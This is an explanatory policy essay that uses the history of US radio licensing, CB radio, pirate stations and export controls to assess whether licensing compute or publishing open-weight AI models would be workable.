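# Licensing access to general-purpose computing and open AI models: what radio, cryptography and export controls show

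## What would a licence for computing or AI models be?

A licence is permission that a person or firm must get from a public authority before they can lawfully do something. Governments have required licences to broadcast, use a two-way radio, own a radio receiver, and export computers or encryption software, and they later relaxed many of these rules. Since 2022 the United States has used licences to control exports of the chips that train artificial intelligence, and in June 2026 it briefly extended export controls to two AI models. How the older licences fared is some of the best evidence on whether a licence for computing power, or for publishing an AI model, would work.

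Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American radio regulator, from 2013 to 2017, traces licensing to a 1217 revision of Magna Carta that required a licence to transfer crown lands (*Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers*, Brookings, 2024). In 1552 Parliament licensed ale-houses to control the disorder in them. Like a modern licence, the ale-house licence barred anyone without it from the trade and imposed duties on those who held it.

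An authority that issues licences can also refuse them, attach conditions or take them back. Its decision can involve many factors. When someone applies for an ordinary American radio station licence, for example, the FCC may demand facts under the U.S. Code about the applicant's citizenship, character, finances and technical qualifications, and about the station's location, frequencies, power, hours and purposes. The FCC must then find that granting the licence would serve the "public interest, convenience, and necessity".

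Several other legal instruments resemble a licence. The US federal *Administrative Procedure Act*, in the National Archives' text, counts registrations and even statutory exemptions as licences. The narrower sense of the word is more useful for comparing radio with AI, because the instruments differ in who has to wait for whom.

Registration puts a name or an object on a list without requiring the authority to make a decision. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), a study of how governments could regulate AI through hardware, lists an international registry of AI chips as a possible measure. Such a registry alone would record who holds the chips and leave the holders free to use them.

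Under a notification rule, people must report a particular activity but do not need permission for it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 worked this way. As Sastry and colleagues describe it, developers had to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic) and share the results of safety tests, and owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

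Under liability law, a company can release a product without asking permission, but a court may later make it pay for harm the product causes. Much of the law that already covers AI works this way. Brookings points out that fraud and discrimination are unlawful whether or not the offender used AI.

A copyright licence is a private owner's permission to use a work, and it has little in common with a public licence. *Unlocking the Weights*, by the law firm Cooley, describes the terms that AI developers attach to downloadable models. These terms limit commercial use, the number of users or the acceptable purposes, and sometimes ban using the model to build a competitor. A developer enforces them as a private party. It cannot exempt anyone from a public licence that the law requires, and a public licence gives nobody a right to the developer's property.

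### What a licence can attach to

A public licence can attach to a person, a device, a facility or an act. These categories overlap. A single radio broadcast, for example, may involve a licensed station, an approved transmitter and a statute about transmitting. The distinction still matters because each type of licence puts the burden on a different party.

Amateur radio is a clear case of a licence for a person. The FCC's *Amateur Radio Service* page explains that operators must first pass an examination given by a team of volunteer examiners, and that the level of skill they show determines their privileges. In return, amateurs can design, build and modify their own stations, and their transmitters mostly need no approval. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, proposed something comparable for AI developers when he called on Congress to create an agency that would license any effort above a certain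 scale of capability. The licence holder would be a company, and the agency could take the licence away.

Manufacturers must get radio devices authorised before marketing them or importing them into the United States, according to the FCC's *Approval Guide*. AI has no exact counterpart. The closest is the American export rule of October 2022 on advanced chips, which uses technical characteristics to cover data-centre hardware but not consumer products such as gaming chips. The seller needs permission to export, but whether the rule applies depends on the chip. A stricter parallel would be a law against selling AI chips without certain built-in limits, such as the caps Sastry and colleagues discuss on how fast chips can communicate with one another.

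Broadcasting is an example of licensing a facility. According to the FCC's *The Public and Broadcasting* (2019), a would-be broadcaster first applies for a construction permit, showing that the proposed station will not cause objectionable interference to others. The permit usually allows three years for building. The owner then certifies that the finished station matches the permit and receives a licence for up to eight years. The FCC licenses individual stations, not the networks, such as CBS or NBC, whose programmes they carry. By 2024, several authors had proposed an AI equivalent, a licence for a large data centre or for using more than a set amount of its capacity.

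Finally, a licence can be required for an act, regardless of who performs it or what equipment they use. Section 301 of the American communications statute, published in the U.S. Code as *License for radio communication or transmission of energy* (2020), forbids anyone to use any equipment to transmit by radio without a licence. According to an archived FCC page, this includes broadcasting at one watt or less, except for AM and FM transmissions that reach about 200 feet.

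Exporting is another such act. An export licence is permission to send controlled items, software or technology abroad or to a foreign person. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues most of these licences. Its rules on *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* cover how it reviews applications and how it can later suspend or revoke licences. The goods on its control list are mainly commercial and not inherently military, according to a glossary from the University of Arkansas at Little Rock.

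Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reported on 13 June that the Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models that the AI company Anthropic had released that week. The department had lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. A government could in principle also require a licence to publish a model for anyone to download.

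### Licences by rule and device certification

Individual applications are slow, and for a technology with millions of users they may be unworkable. Radio regulators have two ways round the problem.

One form is the licence by rule, a general permission that covers everyone who keeps to published conditions. The U.S. Code allows the FCC to authorise certain radio services "by rule", without individual licences, if it finds that doing so serves the public interest. Citizens Band (CB), a short-distance voice radio service, is licensed this way. Anyone of any age may use its 40 channels, except foreign governments, federal agencies and people under a current FCC cease-and-desist order. Under the conditions listed on the FCC's CB page, users may not raise the transmitter's power or attach an amplifier, must stop after five minutes of continuous talk with another station, and must give way to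 emergency messages.

The law still bans unlicensed transmission, but the rule lifts the ban for almost everyone. The FCC can still exclude an individual offender, but it doesn't require an application, so it has no record of who the users are.

The other is device certification, in which the regulator approves a type of equipment before sale and the duty falls on makers and importers instead of each user. An FCC-recognised laboratory tests a sample for the manufacturer, which sends the results to a certification body authorised by the FCC. If the equipment meets the technical standards, the approval covers every identical unit the manufacturer sells. Mobile phones, wireless networking equipment and walkie-talkies go through this process, according to an FCC *Report and Order*. For some other equipment the FCC accepts a supplier's declaration, in which the supplier tests the product, vouches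 for it and keeps the records, which the FCC sees only if it asks.

Certification also makes someone responsible for the equipment's compliance. Under the *Equipment Authorization Procedures* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, that is the certificate holder, unless someone else modifies the device without the holder's authority and so becomes responsible instead. CB radio uses both methods, since the user needs no individual licence but the transmitter must be of a certified type.

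### Compute, weights and two kinds of model

Unlike a radio transmitter, which does one thing, a general-purpose computer can run any program its memory and speed allow, so an inspector cannot tell from the machine what its owner does with it. Sastry and colleagues write that most data centres also mix AI work with other work, and that an outsider who has located one still cannot tell which models it runs unless the owner monitors the machines and reports on their use.

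Compute, the processing power used to train or run AI models, is easy to count. Chips have a rated speed in operations per second, and the size of a training run is the total number of operations it took. The 2023 executive order set reporting thresholds of 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster and 10²⁶ total operations for training a model. A cluster at the first threshold would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to reach the second. A real run would take longer, because chips seldom work at their rated speed.

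Training a model means feeding it large amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The finished weights are stored as a computer file, and anyone with that file, suitable software and enough compute can run the model.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Cooley explains that the term is looser than "open source" because the developer may attach custom terms that ordinary open-source software does not carry. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users send it requests over the internet without holding the weights. The provider can therefore see the requests, refuse some of them, or close an account. Whoever runs a downloaded model is responsible for monitoring and safeguards.

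The two terms overlap, since some companies host open-weight models for customers who would rather not run them. But a customer turned away by one host can go to another or download the model.

Training a leading AI model takes far more hardware than running a copy of it. Sastry and colleagues reported that, as of early 2024, an AI supercomputer linked tens of thousands of chips and drew up to dozens of megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of American homes. The data centre housing it could cover several football fields and cost several billion dollars. By one estimate, only about 140 data centres of the largest class existed in 2023, and chip manufacture was even more concentrated. Running a single copy of a finished model took "perhaps only a few dozen chips", and smaller models needed fewer. According to a leaked Google email quoted by Brookings, one person could experiment with open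 models in an evening on "a beefy laptop".

Running models still takes a lot of computing overall. Amazon's cloud business estimated that running models accounted for about 90 per cent of its AI workload and training for the rest, and a popular service needs thousands of chips to answer all its users. If the model is hosted, the provider owns those chips or rents them from a cloud company. Once a developer has published the weights, the same total use can be spread across machines belonging to many people.

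Chips and weights also differ as property. While one person is using a chip at full capacity, nobody else can use it, and its owner can disconnect any user. Weights are files that can be copied any number of times, and deleting the original does not affect the copies.

### Three tests

Whether people obey a licence requirement depends largely on whether the authority can find the activity, identify who is responsible, and impose a penalty that outweighs the benefit of ignoring the rule. A licence could still do some good if one of these conditions weren't met, and could be a bad idea even if all three were.

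How easily a regulator can find an activity depends partly on the physical signs it produces. The FCC traces illegal radio stations by their signals, using vehicles with direction-finding equipment. Brookings describes one such search that led to a laptop connected to an off-the-shelf transmitter in the attic of a Brooklyn tenement. Large data centres are conspicuous because of their buildings and power supply, although an owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site.

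Finding equipment does not always identify a person, since a transmitter in an attic may have no obvious owner. Much of the paperwork of licensing exists to establish in advance who is responsible. A station licence names its holder, and the American rules on suppliers' declarations require the responsible party to be located in the United States, where the authorities can reach it.

The cost of disobedience depends on the other two tests. Let p be the chance that the authority both finds a violation and traces the person responsible, F the penalty, and b the benefit of ignoring the rule. The rule deters someone who weighs only money when p × F is greater than b. Suppose that skipping a licence saves a user $20 and the fine is $1,000. If the authority catches one violator in ten, the expected fine is $100, so applying for the licence is cheaper. If it catches one in a hundred, the expected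 fine is $10, so ignoring the rule is cheaper.

A higher fine can make up for a low chance of detection only to a point, since people cannot pay more than they have. The penalty can also be the loss of the licence, equipment or access to a market. These losses matter most to a company with premises and customers in the country. An anonymous individual, or a developer abroad with no business there, has much less that the authority can take away.

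## Why were radio stations licensed, and did the licences hold?

The United States required radio licences for about fifteen years before any official had clear legal power to refuse one. Under the Radio Act of 1912, nobody could transmit across state lines without a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. Congress designed the Act for ships and wireless telegraphy, since broadcasting to the public only took shape around 1920. The Act itself set the operating rules. All stations had to give way to distress signals, and commercial stations had to keep off wavelengths between 600 and 1,600 metres, which Congress reserved for the government.

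### From the 1912 Act to the 1927 Act

Intercity Radio, a wireless telegraph company, had been sending messages between New York and other cities since January 1920. When its licence ran out in November 1921, Herbert Hoover, then Secretary of Commerce, refused to issue another, saying he could find no wavelength on which the station would not interfere with others. The company sued, and the D.C. Circuit held in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923) that he had to issue the licence and assign a wavelength, though he could choose the one likely to cause the least interference. Licensing under the 1912 Act was closer to registration. The court quoted the House committee behind the Act, which had described the system as an "enumeration" of stations, much like the government's papers for some 25,000 merchant ships.

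Hoover went on setting licence conditions. Zenith Radio Corporation's licence of September 1925 allowed it to broadcast from Mount Prospect, Illinois, only on Thursdays between 10 p.m. and midnight, and only if General Electric did not want the time for its Denver station. In December Zenith broadcast at other hours and on another wavelength, and the government prosecuted. In *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation* (1926), Judge Wilkerson of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found for the company. He wrote that Congress had given the Secretary no power to add rules to those in the Act. Reading such a power into the Act would also have raised a constitutional problem, because Congress had set no standard for dividing the hours between Zenith and General Electric. At most, Zenith had broken one of the Act's own regulations, which carried a $100 penalty. It had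 not committed the crime of operating without a licence, which carried a fine of up to $500 and the loss of its equipment.

Soon afterwards William Donovan, the Acting Attorney General, reached the same conclusion. The Secretary still had to license every qualified applicant, but could no longer assign channels, fix hours or limit power. Stations scrambled for the better channels, and many new stations opened. The Federal Judicial Center describes the result as chaos on the airwaves. When two stations within range of the same listener use the same or nearly the same frequency, the listener may hear both at once and be unable to follow either.

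Congress responded in December 1926 with a resolution, reprinted in the U.S. Code, that limited broadcasting licences to ninety days and made every applicant sign away any claim to own a wavelength. In February 1927 the Radio Act created a Federal Radio Commission, which could refuse any application that failed a "public interest" test. The FCC, which took over licensing in 1934, still uses that test.

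The new licence survived its early court challenges. In 1929 the government asked for an injunction against a company in the Chicago area that was running a station, WOK, without a licence. Judge Wilkerson, who had ruled against the government in *Zenith*, granted it. *The Courts Strengthen Commission's Position*, a report from the time in the magazine *Radio Broadcast*, called the decision a "broad and substantial upholding of the Radio Act".

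### Three explanations for the 1927 Act

The traditional explanation is that stations were licensed to prevent interference. Justice Felix Frankfurter gave it in a 1943 Supreme Court opinion, which *Radio Regulation Revisited* (Moss and Fein, 2003) quotes at length. He argued that the spectrum could not accommodate everyone who wanted to broadcast, so radio needed regulation as cars needed traffic control. The courts later based a constitutional doctrine on this scarcity.

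This account is flawed because the stations that interfered with each other in 1926 all had licences, or were entitled to them. They lacked an exclusive right to a frequency. The economist Thomas Hazlett made this point in a 1987 working paper, *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, by separating two tasks. The first is to define rights to transmit on a given frequency at a given place and time, and the second is to decide who gets them. Only the first cures interference. Hoover himself had separated the two in 1925, when he suggested that the federal government allot wavelengths and police interference while local communities had a large say in who used each wavelength.

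The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1959 that Congress had made a mistake. Almost everything people buy and sell is scarce, he wrote, and people also interfere with each other if one grows wheat on a field while another uses it as a car park. The usual remedy is to give somebody exclusive rights to the field and let them sell those rights. Congress could have done the same with frequencies, and Coase thought it failed to do so because nobody had seriously considered the idea.

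A court had begun to create such rights. In November 1926, in *Tribune Co. v. Oak Leaves Broadcasting Station*, an Illinois state court ordered a newcomer to stay at least 50 kilocycles away from an established station's frequency, on the principle that the first user had the better claim. Private rights like these would still have shut people out. The broadcast band then ran from roughly 550 to 1,500 kilocycles, so if every station in one city had won the same protection, there would have been room for about twenty at a time, and the Chicago area had more than forty.

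Hazlett argued in a 1990 article that lawmakers understood the property option and rejected it because licensing suited them better. Established broadcasters accepted "public interest" duties, and in return the government kept out new competitors. Politicians gained influence over an important new medium. On this view, the chaos was useful. Hoover did not appeal the *Zenith* ruling, and a Hoover Institution review of Hazlett's later book quotes Hoover's memoirs, in which he blamed the difficulty of getting legislation on "the very success of the voluntary system we had created". Reason (2024) repeats the argument, citing the Federal Radio Commission's description of 1921 to 1926 as "five years of orderly development".

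Charlotte Twight objected to this account in 1998, arguing that *Oak Leaves* could not have been pivotal because Congress had started moving towards a radio law months before the decision. Moss and Fein accept that lawmakers knew about property rights but argue that their motive was fear that a few owners would control political speech. Many quotations support this argument. At a Senate hearing in January 1926, James Couzens of Michigan worried that one company could buy up every station in a district. Luther Johnson, a Texas congressman, said that if a trust bought all the newspapers in the country, others could start new ones, but that if it bought the radio stations the public would be helpless.

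Coase's explanation is the weakest of the three. The same January hearing considered a bill to make applicants disclaim ownership of the airwaves, so Congress had encountered the idea of private rights before *Oak Leaves*. Congress also did not correct the supposed mistake once people had pointed it out. *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users* (Hazlett 1998) lists proposals to charge for licences going back to 1927, including a bill that passed the House in 1932. A law student, Leo Herzel, proposed auctions in 1951. Congress did not allow them until 1993, and even then it exempted ordinary radio and television.

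Choosing between Hazlett and his critics is harder, because a legislator who wanted favours from broadcasters and one who feared a monopoly could both vote for a licence that the government could refuse. One piece of evidence for the critics is the Radio Act's ban on foreign licence holders. The ban reduced the number of possible buyers for a station, as Moss and Fein observe, so station owners seem unlikely to have bargained for it.

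The commission's decision in 1927 not to widen the broadcast band had broad support, although scholars had long treated it as a favour to existing stations because more channels would have meant more competitors. Moss and Lackow (2008), in *Rethinking the Role of History in Law & Economics*, found that every major interest group had publicly opposed a wider band, and that the broadcasters were divided. Moss and Decker, in a chapter of *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that the groups that supported the decision ranged from radio manufacturers to listeners.

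Hazlett's best reply is that Congress re-enacted the 1927 law in full in 1934, after seeing seven years of results. In *The Rationality of U.S. Regulation of the Broadcast Spectrum*, Hazlett (2014) treats the vote as a sign of what Congress had wanted all along, and concludes that it fits his theory and contradicts the other two. The vote does seem to contradict the error theory. The argument is weaker against Moss and Fein, because legislators who feared a monopoly might have been content with several commercial networks, none of which controlled political speech.

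The motives may never be settled, but the effect is less disputed. Moss and Fein themselves say that federal policy favoured commercial broadcasters from the beginning, at the expense of ideological and religious stations, and that the networks benefited greatly. The licences were free, and their holders could sell their stations at a profit. The radio record therefore supports the claim that licensing protects incumbents, in the sense that they gained from it, but does not establish that Congress licensed radio for their sake.

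### Why broadcasters obeyed

A broadcaster cannot hide its signal, because it has to be heard. A station that lowers its power to avoid notice loses listeners.

Most stations also stay where they are. Zenith's licence recorded the latitude and longitude of its transmitter, let officials inspect it at any reasonable time, and barred the company from altering the listed apparatus without approval. If the station broke the rules, the government knew who was responsible and where to find them.

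A commercial station also depends on advertisers, who want to know who they are paying and whether the station will still exist next month. Its owner has spent heavily on equipment that is worth much less without a licence to use it. At the 1926 hearing, the Commerce Department's solicitor said that a station with no transferable licence would have only scrap value. Losing the licence could therefore be a far heavier penalty for the owner than a fine.

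These conditions do not always come together, and pirate radio, meaning broadcasting without a licence, shows what happens when one of them is missing.

### Pirates at sea

In 1964 Radio Caroline began playing pop music to Britain from a ship anchored outside territorial waters, and other stations soon followed. The stations advertised their names all day and the authorities could easily find them, but British licensing law did not apply to them.

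Parliament responded with the Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967, which targeted people on land. It made it a crime to supply an offshore station, to advertise on one or, for British subjects, to work for one. Most of the stations had closed by the time the Act took effect that August. Caroline continued with support from the Netherlands until March 1968, when a Dutch company to which it owed money towed its two ships away. It returned to the air in the 1970s. The pirates also came under pressure from Radio 1, the pop station the BBC launched in September 1967. Still, the Act made it harder for radio ships to get the fuel, food, records and income they needed from Britain.

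### Pirates in the city

An urban pirate is within reach of the law but may have little to lose. In the United States, an operator whom the FCC has traced can switch off, wait and start again, perhaps from another building. Congress tried to strengthen enforcement in January 2020 with the PIRATE Act (Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement), which raised the maximum fine to $100,000 per violation and $2 million in total, ordered yearly sweeps of the five worst markets, and let the FCC penalise landlords who knowingly allow a pirate station on their property. By January 2025, inflation adjustments had raised the limits to $122,661 a day and $2,453,218 in total.

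Congress did not fund this. The FCC's *PIRATE Act Report to Congress* (2022) put the cost at $11 million and said the agency had received none of it. The sweeps began only in the last quarter of 2022.

The agency has since imposed some very large fines. It issued six in the 2025 fiscal year, totalling $3,551,097, according to the FCC's *Preventing Illegal Radio Abuse Through Enforcement Act Annual Report to Congress* (2026). Two-thirds of that was a single fine of $2,391,097 against Fabrice Polynice of North Miami. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2025) in the case cites at least 22 days of illegal broadcasting in February and March 2023. Polynice said he could not pay. The FCC had already fined him in 2013 and 2018, and both fines were still unpaid, according to Radio Online's *FCC Fines North Miami Pirate Radio Operator $2.39 Million*.

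It is unclear how much of the total the government has collected. Radio World's *Pirate Letters Were Sent to 41 Properties Last Year* counted about $14.5 million in proposed fines and $5.5 million in imposed ones between January 2021 and, apparently, December 2024, and noted that the FCC had not reported collecting any of it. The 2026 report to Congress gives no figure for collections either. It does list three settlements from the 2025 fiscal year, in which operators agreed to pay a total of $26,000, and a further $969,440 if they broke the terms, which include staying off the air. The larger penalty may deter them more than the payment does, but only if they believe the government will collect it.

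The FCC cannot force anyone to pay a fine by itself. If a pirate ignores one, the agency can refer the case to the Justice Department, which must go to court. On 4 June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld this system against a claim that it violated the right to a jury trial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026) explains that the Court did so because an FCC order creates no duty to pay until the government has won a fresh trial before a jury.

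AT&T and Verizon, the companies in that case, had paid their fines before any such trial. They are large, easy to find and dependent on the FCC for permission to operate. The PIRATE Act was aimed at unlicensed broadcasters, who are often small, hard to find and not dependent on the FCC's permission. Raising a fine from $20,000 to $2 million makes no difference to someone who will not pay either amount.

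Seizing a station's transmitter is more direct than fining its operator. Radio World reported that one operator never paid a $20,000 fine from 2015. US marshals seized the station's equipment the following year, but the FCC later fined the same operation again.

Landlords are a more promising target, for much the same reason as the offshore stations' advertisers were. They are on record as the building's owners and have something to lose. The FCC sent property owners and managers 45 warning notices in the 2023 fiscal year, 41 in 2024 and 28 in 2025. The decline might mean fewer pirates or just less enforcement. The agency says stations often go quiet for a time and then return.

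Enforcement continued through the autumn of 2026. In October the FCC affirmed three fines of $20,000 each (McLane, 2026, *FCC Declines Leniency for Massachusetts Radio Pirate*). Jacobson (2026), in *FCC Affirms Fines For Pirate Radio Operations*, asked what would happen if the fines went unpaid. In November the FCC sent a notice to a couple who own an apartment complex in Brooklyn (Langan, 2026, *FCC Targets New York City Landlords Over 105.5 FM Signal*).

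The station licence has held among businesses that want to broadcast openly and keep their investment, but it has never eliminated small unlicensed stations whose operators can replace a cheap transmitter and ignore a fine.

### Where the comparison with computing fails

Listeners to a licensed station may hear a pirate broadcasting on the same frequency. Because this damages the station's signal, the station has a strong reason to complain. The FCC used such complaints to choose the five markets for its sweeps, so licensed broadcasters do some of the regulator's work of finding pirates.

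Computing has no equivalent of radio interference. Two neighbours can run the same AI model at the same moment without disrupting each other. They may compete to buy chips and electricity, but prices already ration those, as Coase wanted them to ration frequencies.

The fear of concentrated control applies better to AI, but only in part. Few companies can afford to train the largest models, which might remind a legislator of the airwaves in the 1920s. But the limit is cost, and a rival with enough money can build another data centre. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the situation is closer to that of Johnson's newspapers.

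Frankfurter's traffic argument thus gives no reason to license computing. A government would have to justify licensing by the harm particular computations do to other people, such as an AI-assisted attack on a hospital's network. The hospital would notice the attack but, unlike a radio station with a pirate on its frequency, might have no signal to trace to the machine responsible.

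## Why did governments stop licensing ordinary radio users and listeners?

Broadcast stations numbered in the thousands, so the FCC could keep track of most of them. Two-way radios were harder to track. By June 1975 there were 1.5 million licences for Citizens Band (CB), the short-distance voice service, and almost 6 million authorised transmitters. Eight years later the FCC stopped requiring CB users to apply for a licence, and it has since done the same for the radios on many boats and aircraft and for many walkie-talkies.

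The 1975 figures come from *Actions Taken or Needed to Curb Widespread Abuse of the Citizens Band* (1975), an audit by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which examined federal agencies for Congress. The FCC created a radio service for the general public in 1945, but suitable low-cost equipment did not exist, and by 1958 the FCC had issued only 40,000 licences. That year it opened another set of frequencies that worked with cheaper radios, which became CB. The FCC meant CB for business, necessary personal messages and certain emergencies. In 1965 it banned nonessential conversation, and violations increased.

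Almost anyone could get a CB licence. Applicants did not have to show that they needed a radio, and by 1975 an examiner spent about two minutes on each application. The FCC did not choose between applicants, unlike in broadcasting. In practice, the licence put the holder's name and address on file and made the holder liable to fines.

### The CB boom

Demand for CB rose sharply after the oil embargo of 1973–74, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *CB radio*. The United States adopted a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit, and truck drivers used CB to warn each other about speed traps. In 1973 the Pennsylvania state police asked the FCC to identify the truckers, but the communications statute barred the agency from disclosing what it overheard. GAO asked officials in every state about illegal uses of CB, and 42 of the 45 states that replied reported that people were using it to break the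 law or avoid the police. Officials in two states thought the benefits, such as reports of drunk drivers and accidents, far outweighed the harm.

In the fiscal year ending in June 1975, the FCC received 31,000 complaints about CB violations, 55 per cent of all its complaints about radio interference. For less than $85, a user could buy an amplifier that raised a transmitter's power to about ten times the legal limit, enough to disrupt television reception nearby.

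CB users had problems too. GAO surveyed businesses whose licences were about to expire and received 339 usable replies. Of those that answered the question, 62 per cent completed half or fewer of their calls on the first attempt, and 31 per cent did not intend to renew. Most businesses that were leaving or undecided still needed a radio service. The most common reason for leaving was that other people's chatter had filled the channels.

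The FCC wanted 13 travelling enforcement teams but had money for only four. A team would spend several evenings in a city, searching for violators with direction-finding equipment. On the searches GAO watched, finding one violator took up to 60 minutes. The FCC often heard violations without being able to tell who was responsible. The rules required users to give their call signs, but many used names such as "Silver Fox" and "Bootlegger" instead. Failure to identify the station was the most common offence, accounting for 2,398 of the 9,600 violations the FCC cited in fiscal 1974.

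The teams had no lasting effect on violations, and the FCC could not properly measure their short-term effect. It compared the number of violations before and after each visit, but often did the second count on a Sunday evening, when people might use their radios differently from the rest of the week.

### Why it paid to stay unlicensed

A 1962 law let the FCC fine CB licence holders $100 for each rule they wilfully broke, up to a total of $500. The FCC could not fine people without a licence. It could ask the Justice Department to prosecute them, but it considered this too severe for most cases and normally sent a warning letter. In practice, therefore, only users who had bought a licence risked a fine.

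Nobody had a reliable figure for the share of all CB users who were unlicensed. Inspections of CB-equipped trucks found that nearly 57 per cent of the operators had no licence, but truckers were probably not typical, since many had a particular reason to stay anonymous. The FCC estimated that about a third of all serious violators were unlicensed, while other estimates ranged from 50 to 80 per cent.

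Licence holders had little to fear either. In fiscal 1974 the FCC assessed $264,000 in fines but collected only $55,011, in 696 payments. It routinely reduced most $100 fines to $25, and federal prosecutors were reluctant to pursue people for such small debts. The FCC also could not revoke a licence for non-payment of a fine.

The fines collected came to roughly five cents for each of the about 1.1 million licences in force. This is approximate because the licence count dates from the end of 1974, six months after the fiscal year closed. A five-year licence cost $20, or $4 a year.

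Careless users could expect to pay more in fines than the average. If one licence holder in ten broke the rules, and the FCC fined only those people, each of them could expect to pay about 50 cents a year, still only an eighth of what the licence cost.

The FCC and GAO wanted Congress to allow fines for unlicensed users. This would have been fairer, but it would not have made a licence worth buying on financial grounds. Suppose the FCC had collected fines from unlicensed users at the same rate as from licensed ones, about one a year for every 1,600 people. The fine would have had to exceed about $6,300 to outweigh the $4 a year saved by not having a licence, but the average payment in 1974 was $79.

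More than a million people held licences anyway, so most of them cannot have been considering only the money. Many rule-breakers may not have made a calculation either. Joseph Casey, an FCC investigations chief, told The Christian Science Monitor that they "just bought a radio, plugged it in, and mimicked what they heard". The Government Printing Office sold copies of the CB rules for $5.35, which was more than the licence itself cost after the FCC cut the fee to $4 in early 1975.

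### How the CB licence ended

GAO expected the lower fee to persuade some unlicensed users to apply. In June 1975 the FCC also stopped routinely reducing fines. Two months later it largely gave up on preventing small talk, removing it from the list of prohibited uses but not adding it to the permitted ones. Monitoring small talk had required recording and transcribing conversations, which had become impractical with millions of transmitters in use.

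Applications then rose to about 600,000 a month, according to *C B Radio* by FCC commissioner James Quello (1976). The agency could not keep up, and many buyers began transmitting before their licences arrived. The FCC responded with an interim permit that let people transmit as soon as they had posted their application. Its list of names and addresses also had gaps, and the post office had returned between 5,000 and 6,000 items of licence paperwork, in some cases because the applicant had moved or the address was wrong.

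The FCC relieved some of the congestion by increasing the number of channels from 23 to 40, which the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Citizens Band Radio* dates to 1977. It also stopped charging for licences that year, after court decisions against its fees. In 1978 Congress let it fine unlicensed users, which it previously could not do.

Many people still did not apply for a licence. In 1982 Congress estimated that 2 million CB operators, about a tenth of the total, were unlicensed, according to the Washington Post report *FCC Ready to Set Aside CB License Requirement* (Mayer, 1982). When the FCC ended the requirement the next year, it had about 6 million CB and model-control licensees, which would make the unlicensed about a quarter of licensed and unlicensed users combined. The two estimates may differ because a licence could cover more than one person.

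Widespread disobedience was therefore only part of the reason for ending the licence, since most users apparently had one by then. The larger problem was that the licence did very little. Mayer reported that the FCC was still receiving 55,000 applications a month and automatically approving every one. In a 2017 draft order, *Part 95 Personal Radio Service Reform*, the FCC said Congress had acted because the benefits of licensing large numbers of low-powered stations did not justify the administrative cost.

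The *Communications Amendments Act of 1982* allowed the FCC to authorise CB and the radio control of models by rule, without individual licences. The agency did so in 1983, which also ended the minimum age of 18. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the change would save more than $360,000 a year. Across 6 million licensees, that saving was only about six cents each, plus the trouble of applying, so the FCC evidently saw very little value in the licence.

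CB was already going out of fashion when the licence ended, so what happened afterwards is weak evidence of the effect of ending it. The number of licence holders had peaked at about 14 million in 1979 and fallen to between 5 and 8 million by 1983. Violations had also fallen, and the FCC had disbanded its special enforcement groups, partly because of budget cuts. Officials denied that they ended the licence because of CB's decline, but the decline did make the decision less risky.

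### Fines without individual licences

CB remained regulated after individual licensing ended. Users still had to follow the rules on power and equipment, and manufacturers had to pack a copy of the rules with every radio. But the FCC gave up on some rules it had struggled to enforce. According to its CB page, users may now choose any on-air pseudonym.

Congress also made it easier to punish CB users. Before the FCC can fine someone who neither holds nor needs an individual licence, it usually has to send a warning and give the person a chance to stop. The *Federal Communications Commission Authorization Act of 1983* removed this step for people transmitting in services authorised by rule, including CB. In 2000, *Public Law 106-521* let state and local governments enforce some CB rules.

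CommLawBlog, a blog about communications law, describes one such fine. John Hays had used an amplifier to raise his CB radio's power to 750 watts, when the limit was four. He destroyed the amplifier after FCC staff visited and explained the rules. A few months later he was using another one, this time at 75 watts, and the FCC fined him $15,000 for operating without a licence.

The FCC reasoned that the general permission covered only radios that met its conditions. Hays's radio did not, so he needed an individual licence and had none. CommLawBlog called this unfair because the FCC no longer issued individual CB licences and, even if it still did, would never have issued one for 75 watts. The FCC could instead have fined him for excessive power (base fine $4,000) and unauthorised equipment (base fine $5,000).

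The objection is reasonable, but it concerns what the offence is called and how large the fine is. Under either approach, the FCC could punish Hays for breaking a condition of the general permission even though his name had never been on a list, but it still had to find him.

### Boats, aircraft and walkie-talkies

In 1996 the FCC ended individual radio licensing for many boats and aircraft that stayed within the United States and were not required by statute or treaty to carry a radio. The change affected about 581,000 ship licences and 131,000 aircraft licences, according to the FCC's *Amendment of Parts 80 and 87 of the Commission's Rules* (1996).

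These licences had become redundant. A boat on a domestic trip usually identified itself by name, and an aircraft used the number it already had from the Federal Aviation Administration. All users shared the same channels, so the FCC was not reserving a frequency for anyone. A few commenters, including the National Boating Federation, warned that ending the licence would make boating less safe. But the FCC pointed out that these operators had never had to pass a test or show they knew how to use a radio.

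The licence may even have made boating more dangerous. The Coast Guard told the FCC that the licence and its fees had discouraged people from carrying safety equipment. Many members of a boat owners' association had said they would rather go without a radio than pay. The FCC's decision applied mainly to short-range radios, radar and emergency beacons. Long-distance ship radios still needed a licence because people might use them for international communication.

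Walkie-talkies followed a path closer to CB's. In 1996 the FCC also created the Family Radio Service for very short-distance conversations. *Establishment of the Family Radio Service* (1996) describes the service as "unlicensed". An older service, the General Mobile Radio Service (GMRS), offered greater range but required an individual licence. Manufacturers then began selling cheap handheld radios that worked on both. Anyone could buy one in a shop, but using some of its channels required a licence.

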